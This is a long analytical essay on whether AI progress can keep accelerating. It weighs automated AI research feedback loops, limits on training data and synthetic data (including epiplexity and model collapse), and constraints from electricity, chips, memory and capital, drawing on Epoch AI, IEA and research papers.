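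They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. The index has risen about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Gaining one point therefore requires algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient. If λ/β is 1, the loop sustains itself when each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive than the older model does.

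Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with what happened over the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. By 2026, engineers surveyed for the safety report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview thought it had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Reaching 15% a point would have required about an elevenfold gain.

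The real figure is probably even lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, and faster engineering speeds up only part of the research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same rise.

However, the average does not show when the gain occurred. If all of the fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it amounts to about 17% a point, enough to pass the threshold. The result is also sensitive to λ/β. If algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the ratio is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%. The paper's conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but the evidence does not rule out the opposite. Cunningham and colleagues believe the benefit per point is rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

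### Ideas need experiments

AI research requires compute as well as researchers' work. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. If researchers' work accounts for a third of research effort and experiments for two thirds, doubling the number of researchers while compute stays fixed raises total effort by only about 26%. With these shares, automating researchers would make progress accelerate only if λ/β exceeded 3.

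It is unclear how far researchers can substitute for experiments. A careful researcher may learn the same thing from fewer runs, and Genewein and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to propose better hypotheses. But if research needs ideas and experiments in fixed proportions, extra researchers without extra compute add nothing. One attempt to estimate the degree of substitution from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute was inconclusive.

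Some algorithmic improvements also work best in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. If T stays at 100, capability can't rise above 10,000 however good the algorithms become. The authors add that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their compute kept growing. If it stopped, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

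A bottleneck can also make an acceleration short-lived. Suppose a training run has two stages, each using half the compute, and AI makes the second stage ten times as efficient. Total compute falls to 55% of what it was. Even if the second stage needed no compute, the total would fall only to 50%, because AI had not made the first stage more efficient.

Automated researchers may also run out of ideas. METR let AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it resembles the pattern in which the easy problems are solved first and further attempts yield less and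 less.

### What AI researchers expect to bind

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more difficulty with having ideas. Two thought that producing ideas would be easy and that the difficulty would be telling good ones from bad.

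One researcher at an AI company argued that human time stops being a major constraint on progress once models can judge their own answers, which would make the limit a threshold rather than a gradual one. The small self-training systems stalled because they judged their own answers poorly. Their results support the researcher's diagnosis, but also suggest that reliable self-judgement is hard to achieve.

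In interviews, researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen first-hand how earlier objections failed. Sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to impress investors. The interviews can't show who is right, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the interviews date from August and September 2025. Models have since done better on some AI optimisation problems than people who were given 8 to 40 hours, but they still do badly at complex debugging.

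### Eighteen times as many researchers

Genewein and colleagues reply most directly to Bloom's evidence. The 18-fold increase in chip researchers took more than four decades because people take years to train. A company that had AI systems as good as human researchers could run about 20 times as many within hours by moving compute from other work, or within weeks by installing more hardware. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an 18-fold increase takes about 15 months. It takes about two years if spending stays constant and only hardware and algorithms improve.

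The ratios in the earlier table show where this reply works. A tenfold increase in research effort is 3.3 doublings, which would support about 20 doublings of chip density, 3.3 doublings of AI efficiency, or half a doubling of soybean yield if thought were the only input. But nobody could double chip density 20 times in a year, because new chips need factories and physical tests, and soybean breeders have to wait for plants to grow. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues limit their argument to the thinking part of research and expect the rest to depend on the field. The reply is strongest for mathematics, where a proof checker replaces the experiment, and for software that takes little compute to run.

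The two sides lead to different methods for forecasting AI itself. If experiments and large training runs are the bottleneck, ability should track effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the relation that Cunningham and colleagues use implies a gain of about 15 points a year on the Epoch index. If only algorithms improved, effective compute would grow threefold a year and the gain would be about 7 points, probably shrinking over time as the compute for experiments fell behind. A gain of 7 points a year would still be substantial, since the whole rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 was 16 points.

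If the loop passes the threshold, extending past trends will give dates that are too late, and the error will grow with each generation of models. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8%. Both groups answered before the recent surge in companies' use of coding agents.

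AI companies have much of the data that could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public figures for how much companies spend on running AI systems for research.

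## Whether data limits growth

Forecasts that extrapolate effective compute assume that developers will also find enough training data. Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and the supply of that text grows much more slowly than compute. Once developers have used all of it, extra training compute will improve models less unless developers can also use compute to generate new training data.

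### Why more compute needed more text

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

With a fixed budget, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the best performance, a balance that researchers call compute-optimal. Putting this ratio into the formula gives

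tokens = √(20/6 × training compute)

so four times as much compute calls for twice as much text.

| Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 0.65 trillion | 13 trillion |
| 5 × 10^26 | 2 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 | 20 trillion | 410 trillion |

Many developers now overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more text than this rule recommends because the smaller model is cheaper to run. At five times the optimal ratio of text to parameters, a developer with the same compute uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text.

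### The stock of human text

The best-known estimate of the supply of training text is *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), which they revised in 2024. They used the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages, to estimate that the indexed web contains around 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that only 10% to 40% of this was good enough for training, but that training on the same text repeatedly could be as useful as having up to five times as much text.

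Under the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give a revised estimate of about 300 trillion tokens for the effective stock, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, while the web grew by at most 10% a year. If those trends continue, a single training run will use the whole stock in about 2028, with an 80% chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032. Overtraining brings the date forward to 2027 at five times the optimal ratio and to 2025 at 100 times.

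In 2022, researchers expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They later pushed the date back because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as useful as books and scientific papers, and because models could train on the same text several times without much loss.

In August 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 was still repeating the 2026–2032 range in *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026). By this estimate, developers have probably not used up the stock. The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. A compute-optimal run of that size needs 41 trillion tokens, about a seventh of the stock. With 100-fold overtraining it would need 410 trillion, more than the central estimate of the stock. These token counts probably overstate how much text a reasoning model needs, because part of its training compute goes to reinforcement learning,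 which needs problems rather than text.

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has nevertheless claimed that AI training has already "exhausted" human knowledge, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. That may be true of the most carefully selected text, which Villalobos and colleagues first estimated at only about 10 trillion tokens, but it is probably not true of the web as a whole.

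AI companies may have trouble getting access to data before they run short of it. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79% of large news sites block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and that Reddit receives about $60 million a year for access to its discussions. AI companies have also begun buying used books in orders of up to a million, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*.

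Some new human text is also moving off the public web. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 questions a month on the website Stack Overflow. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, the number had fallen below 50,000 because people asked AI instead, 爱范儿 reports. Their questions are now in private conversations with AI companies' products. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) describes a Pew finding that more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI authorship.

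Developers can also train on images, video and audio. With these included, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens will be available by 2030. Even the lower figure would allow a training run over 100 times the size of Grok 4's. The upper figure is 50 times the lower one but would allow about 3,000 times as much compute, because the compute a dataset can use grows roughly with the square of its size. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls the shortage "surmountable" with these sources and machine-generated data.

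### Training longer on the same text

Progress would not stop as soon as developers ran out of new text, because they can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated in 2023 that repetition is worth at most as much as having 3 to 15 times the text. Villalobos and colleagues assumed no more than five times, because a model learns less from each pass than from the last, and reaching 15 would take so many passes that training would be very inefficient.

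The developer can also keep enlarging the model. Researchers often describe a model's prediction error with the formula

error = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. If D cannot grow, a larger model reduces only the middle term.

Suppose α and β are both 0.3. Compute-optimal training then makes the last two terms equal, so an infinitely large model would halve their sum. A developer with unlimited text could also halve it with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, since 10^0.3 is about 2. That takes 100 times the compute. Villalobos and colleagues similarly calculated that, with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still bring gains equivalent to about two orders of magnitude more compute before levelling off. Getting close to that plateau would take much more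 than 100 times the compute, because enlarging only the model is inefficient.

These estimates may be too pessimistic. A commenter in the forum thread *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* expects text to be in "some trouble" even at 2026 levels of compute, but adds that published research on data efficiency almost always assumed unlimited data, so researchers might find better methods with a few years of deliberate work. Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers on both sides, including Ho and colleagues, who argue in a 2024 study that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as adding data. If so, better algorithms would relieve the shortage without anyone writing more text.

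### What processing cannot add

Developers can use compute to generate synthetic data in almost any quantity. According to one 2024 report, OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion words a day.

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, limits what such data can contain. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that people have collected, and Y anything a computer produces from X alone. Then

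I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that the data reveal about the fact on average.

Suppose that 60 of 100 patients recover after taking a new drug. The true recovery rate is then probably between 50% and 70%. A computer could fit a model to these patients and simulate 10,000 more, which would seem to narrow the range to between 59% and 61%. But the simulated patients would add no new information about the drug, so the extra precision would be false.

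### Why AlphaZero could learn from its own games

AlphaZero succeeded at Go and chess without human games, which the inequality seems to rule out. The rules of chess fit on a page, and AlphaZero's training program is fairly short. Yet the trained network takes up megabytes and holds much knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces.

AlphaZero produced its own training data by playing against itself. Its network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search looked ahead from those suggestions to find a better move. The network then learned to predict both the search's chosen moves and the result of the game. This improved its suggestions, so the next search could find even better moves.

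This is consistent with the inequality, because the rules already determine the best move in every position. A player with unlimited compute could work out those moves and would learn nothing from AlphaZero's games. Real players can't do that much calculation, so they benefit when somebody else has done part of it. Similarly, publishing the prime factors of a 600-digit number adds no information in the theorem's sense, since the number already determines them, but it saves other people an enormous amount of work.

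### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of what a learner with limited compute can get from data. The learner has to describe some data X in as few bits as possible. It chooses a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data and must run within a time limit T. The best program minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

where P(X) is the probability that the program gives to the actual data. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, in bits, and represents the structure that the learner can extract. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, is whatever still looks random to that learner.

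A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has low entropy and low epiplexity. A long series of coin tosses and the output of a good pseudorandom number generator both have high entropy but almost no epiplexity. A short program produces the generator's output, but if one-way functions exist, no learner restricted to polynomial time can find the pattern without the generator's secret starting number.

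Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps.

| Rule | A cell's next state | Epiplexity | Remaining randomness | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low | Error soon stops falling |
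| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is on | Low | High | No progress |
| 54 | Its own state, reversed if either neighbour is on | High | Medium | Slow, continued progress |

Generating data with rules 15, 30 and 54 took the same amount of compute, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. Under rule 15, the row has only shifted after 48 steps, so there is little to learn. Rule 30 produces patterns that the models could not predict at all. Rule 54 creates recognisable shapes that move and collide, and the models kept learning about them.

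The benefit also depends on how much compute the learner has. As models trained on rule 54 got more compute, epiplexity first rose because they learned more of the moving shapes. Above a certain budget, a model that could apply the rule step by step did better, and epiplexity fell abruptly because a short program was now enough. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the same reasoning to simulated market crises. A risk model can learn from the simulated price movements alone, but it may learn little from them if it also has the simulator's code.

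Epiplexity is an imperfect guide to useful data because it measures how much structure a learner extracts, and much of that structure can be irrelevant to the task the developer cares about. It is also hard to measure. The simpler of two methods adds up how far a model's error during training exceeds its final error. It typically gives values several times larger than the more rigorous method, although the two often rank datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method provides a low-compute signal for steering training from one batch of data to the next.

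More compute doesn't raise epiplexity indefinitely either. If prediction error follows the formula above, the structure a model can extract from a fixed dataset approaches a ceiling proportional to D^(1−β), where D is the dataset's size. With β at 0.3, doubling the data raises the ceiling by about 62%.

### Model collapse

Training on synthetic data can also make models worse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before. *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, an article in the Korean newspaper 아시아경제, reports that within a few generations the models no longer reflected the original data and began to produce gibberish. This decline, called model collapse, begins with the loss of rare cases.

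Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and that each generation of a model learns only from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Once that happens, no later generation can learn about the disease, because each one learns only from the previous generation's output.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse disappears if developers keep the real data and add the synthetic data to it. Their point also holds in a simple statistical example. Suppose the first generation estimates an average from n real measurements, then generates n artificial ones centred on its estimate, and later generations do the same. If each generation uses only the newest batch, every round adds the same amount of variance (the average squared error). If it uses every batch so far, batch g makes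 up 1/g of the data and adds only 1/g² as much variance.

| Generation | Variance if each batch replaces the last | Variance if all batches are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

If all the data are kept, the variance never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its starting value. It also never falls below its starting value, and the hundredth generation is slightly worse than the first, which used only the real measurements. Keeping the real data prevents collapse in this example, but the synthetic data add no information, as the data processing inequality implies.

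Synthetic data can be more useful when a reliable verifier checks it, because the check adds information that the model lacked. The deterioration that Shumailov and colleagues reported is therefore a poor guide to training on proofs or programs that have passed a test. It is more relevant to training on essays and news articles, for which no exact test exists.

### Rules, simulators and measurements

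Compute can best replace data where exact rules determine the answers, as in mathematics, board games and much of programming. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry, which trained only on synthetic data from attempts to solve geometry problems. A shortage of human text would do little to stop such a system from improving. Developers still need problems of suitable difficulty, and *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses epiplexity to identify them. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the same measure to choose and generate training data, but notes that good sequences of training material are hard to find and often require expensive trial runs.

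Fields such as weather forecasting and engineering have good but imperfect simulators, which combine known laws with past measurements to calculate consequences that nobody has worked out before. But a model trained on the results also learns the simulator's mistakes. Suppose that single runs vary randomly by 20% and the simulator is also consistently off by 2%. Averaging 100 runs reduces the random error to 2%, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.2%, but the simulator's own 2% error remains, and only a comparison with the real world can reveal it.

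Genewein and colleagues think AI systems may overcome a data shortage "relatively smoothly" by generating their own experience in simulations and in the real world. Simulated experience can only develop what the simulation's designers and their data put into it, while real-world experience adds new measurements. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI systems will eventually need to learn from the real world to surpass human knowledge of it.

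Existing data and known rules are not enough to answer some questions, such as whether a new drug has a rare side effect, how many fish live in an unsurveyed lake, or what voters think of a policy announced yesterday. A shortage of human text would also keep models from learning obscure facts that few people have written down.

A lack of data stops progress on a question when two or more answers fit all the available evidence equally well. More compute can't show which answer is correct without new data, but it can reduce the number of measurements needed. Suppose that 1,000 explanations are equally likely, only one is correct, and each experiment gives a reliable yes or no. Testing the explanations one at a time could take 999 experiments. If a researcher or an AI system can design each experiment to rule out about half of the remaining explanations, ten are enough. Nine can't always be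 enough, however much compute goes into planning them, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 512 explanations.

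## Whether energy, chips and money limit growth

Even with enough data, developers can keep up the recent pace of progress only if effective compute keeps growing. That takes either more chips, with the electricity to run them and the money to pay for both, or algorithms that need less computation.

### What effective compute consists of

Genewein and colleagues multiply the gains from hardware, spending and algorithms to get 11.25, and round this down to tenfold growth a year. The table compares their annual growth factors with those in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of statistics updated in November.

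| | Genewein and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5 | 1.49 |
| Spending | 2.5 | 3.5 (cost of training a leading model) |
| Compute used to train the leading models | 4 | 5 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | | 2.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | at least 3 | |

The compute used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year, while the computing power of new chips has grown only 2.5-fold. Companies can sustain this for a while by training for longer and taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would be using about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could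 grow little faster than chip production.

Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain factor. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that it improves threefold to sixfold a year. Falling AI prices are a poor measure of this improvement because, according to Gundlach and colleagues, they are partly due to market forces.

If spending stopped growing, better hardware (1.5-fold a year) and algorithms (threefold a year) would still raise effective compute 4.5-fold a year. A tenfold increase would take 18 months instead of 11. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, effective compute would grow ninefold.

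A flat budget also buys new chips every year. Suppose the total computing power of the chips bought each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually, and spending then levels off while each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before. If old chips stay in service, the total stock of computing power grows by 90% in the first year, 71% in the second and 62% in the third, and the growth rate slowly approaches 50%.

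### Electricity and grid connections

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Its newer *World Energy Outlook*, from November 2026, raises the forecast to 1,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

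A rise to 3% of the world's electricity implies much slower growth in compute than the industry has had. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecasts that AI-focused data centres will triple their power use by 2030. By Epoch AI's estimate, the computation per watt of AI training chips has grown about 1.28-fold a year, which compounds to 3.4-fold over five years. At that rate, tripling their power would let AI-focused data centres do roughly ten times as much computing, whereas 2.5-fold annual growth in compute would require nearly a hundred times as much. Either efficiency will improve far faster than it has, or the IEA's forecast for power is too low, or compute growth will slow sharply.

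The IEA expects bottlenecks to last for years, and its forecast already allows for them. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply at their peak, and the agency does not expect companies to build all of them. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports that over 2,500 gigawatts (GW) of projects worldwide are waiting for a grid connection, including power plants and storage as well as large users. Annual investment in grids, now $400 billion, would have to rise by about half to meet demand in 2030.

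Some developers plan to bypass the queue by building their own power plants. By August 2026, companies had plans for about 180 GW of new gas plants linked to data centres in the United States, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. That is almost as much as the European Union's total gas capacity. Many such plants are never built, but the plans suggest that the obstacle is the time it takes to connect and build, not a shortage of energy.

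### The 2024 forecast and what companies have built

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute GPT-4 probably took. Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint and chip production the second.

Epoch AI's estimate of the power needed for the 2030 training run starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 chips that drew up to 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would need 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower numerical precision to halve the power needed, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

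Epoch AI also considered a limit on speed. A model trains on one batch of data after another, and each batch takes time to pass through the model. Larger batches save time only up to a point, so adding chips eventually stops helping. Epoch AI put this limit at 3 × 10^30 operations or more, well above the forecast.

Construction has been fast since then. The 93 purpose-built AI data centres that the IEA tracks increased their capacity tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026, and will have about 50 GW when complete. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months and its computing power every seven months. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. It has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit.

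At 8-bit precision, an H100 can do 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs achieve about 30% of that. By a rough calculation, Colossus 2 could therefore do about 2.3 × 10^28 operations in 300 days, roughly a ninth of the 2 × 10^29 forecast for 2030. Meta plans a site with 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which could do nearly a third of the forecast amount in the same time. Doing all of it would take about 13 million H100-equivalents. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, one site will be that large in 2028. If it grows only as fast as Meta's plan implies, that will happen in 2029.

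The forecast therefore looks attainable as far as buildings and chips go. It is less clear whether anyone is training models on that schedule. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, and the forecast is for a run 400 times larger. If the largest run grew fourfold a year from there, it would reach that size in late 2029, but companies have published too little about their recent models for outsiders to check the trend.

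### Memory and packaging

Chip production has become a constraint alongside power. AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor so data reaches it quickly. This memory accounted for 63% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2026, up from 52% two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The IEA lists memory among the main bottlenecks, along with power equipment and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor in one unit.

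Customers want more computing power than the industry can deliver. The hourly price of renting a graphics processor rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the supply of compute still fell short of demand despite record investment.

The supply of computing power is still growing quickly. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, delivered twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Across the industry, new computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

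### Capital spending and revenue

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip. At that price, the 33 GW still to come at the sites the IEA tracks would cost about $1.25 trillion.

Large technology companies have paid for most of the expansion out of their profits, but that source is running out. Five of them invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected this to rise by 75% in 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

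AI companies' revenue has risen fast enough to attract lenders. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, much of which investors arranged before the jump in revenue.

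Lenders committed $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease, and Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of it. The guaranteed loans mostly pay 5.75% interest, while the remaining $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for 2026 and 2027, but Broadcom also profits from the AI boom, so a collapse in demand could weaken it just when lenders needed its guarantee.

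Fourfold annual growth in compute would be much harder to sustain over a longer period. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI compute, global spending on it would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, because hardware improvements contribute only the remaining factor of 1.5. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $19 trillion in 2030, almost a fifth of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop otherwise, because companies would still have better chips and could train new models on the compute they had.

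### When reinforcement learning catches up

Compute for the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models grew much faster than compute for the rest of training, and that growth was bound to slow. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) examined this reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much compute in this stage as o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

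Reinforcement learning compute could grow this fast because it started so small. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 operations and cost about $1 million, a fifth as much as the training before it. For a comparable Nvidia model, the share was below 1%. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10^26 operations in total. A developer who started at R1's level and increased reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months would reach that total in about nine months. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year.

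Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, found that a gain that takes 100 times as much inference compute takes 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. If that gain is 60 points on a test, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 15 points. Increasing that compute tenfold every four months would therefore add 45 points a year, while increasing it fourfold a year would add only about nine. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted S-shaped curves, in which gains eventually level off, to experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

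No leading developer seems to have published how much compute it now uses for reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say whether Epoch AI's analysis proved right in 2026. Growth in that compute must have slowed already or will slow soon, because tenfold every four months is a thousandfold a year, while Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

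Epoch AI also thought that progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards, but there is no sign of that yet. The best score on its Capabilities Index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning had gained six points a year. This may be because compute was never the main cause of progress. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* treats o1's advantage over its predecessor as a major algorithmic innovation that took little extra training compute. Longer reasoning and better training problems may also have made up for slower growth in compute.

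### The physical floor

Physics sets a minimum for the energy that ordinary computing uses. In 1961, Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

An H100 draws 700 watts and does about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so each operation takes 7 × 10^-13 joules. This is about 240 million times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But a single multiplication erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, the chip still uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy, and reaching that minimum would take 50 years if efficiency improved 1.28-fold a year.

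Engineers will run into other limits long before that. A transistor that switched with so little energy would make constant mistakes, because random heat could flip it. The chance of an accidental flip is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. A chip with 100 billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second makes nearly 10^25 switches a day. Limiting it to one error a day requires an E of about 57 kT, over 80 times Landauer's minimum. Chips also spend much of their energy sending data along wires. They have to switch quickly too, and a device can approach that minimum only by working very slowly.

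### Dettmers' case that hardware is nearly exhausted

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who works on running models efficiently, believes the practical limits are already close. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues that people who predict artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) overlook the physical reality of computation. In FirstMark's podcast debate *The End of GPU Scaling?*, he bases his case on diminishing returns and the resources needed to move data, and claims that graphics processors will not improve meaningfully.

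A processor can work only on numbers that have arrived from memory, so faster arithmetic is wasted if the data comes too slowly. Some past gains also cannot be repeated indefinitely. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 doubles an H100's speed, but three more halvings would leave only one bit per number.

Dan Fu of the computing company Together AI, his opponent in the debate, replied that developers leave much of their existing hardware idle. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he expects another roughly tenfold gain from designing software and hardware together. Large training runs typically use 30–40% of a chip's peak speed, so full use would give only about a threefold gain, and the rest would have to come from new designs.

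So far the evidence favours Fu. Over a recent year, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did nearly 1.8 times as much useful work. Compute per dollar has also risen, staying nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This doesn't refute Dettmers, since engineers can exhaust unused capacity too.

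Even if he is right, his conclusion would matter less for total growth than it first seems. If compute per dollar stopped improving tomorrow, spending and algorithms would still raise effective compute 7.5-fold a year. Power supply would be the bigger problem, because without more efficient chips, electricity use would have to grow as fast as physical compute.

### What slower growth would cost

Under logarithmic returns, annual progress depends on the logarithm of the factor by which effective compute grows:

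points a year = m × ln(growth factor)

On the Epoch index, Cunningham and colleagues' estimate makes m about 6.5. The table applies this to Genewein and colleagues' three factors.

| What keeps improving | Growth in effective compute a year | Index points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25-fold | 15.7 |
| Spending and algorithms | 7.5-fold | 13.1 |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5-fold | 9.8 |
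| Algorithms only | 3-fold | 7.1 |

Even a modest slowdown in compute growth would have an immediate effect. If physical compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the index would rise by about 11.6 points a year instead of 16.2. Answers would arrive 28% more slowly, even though total compute would still be growing.

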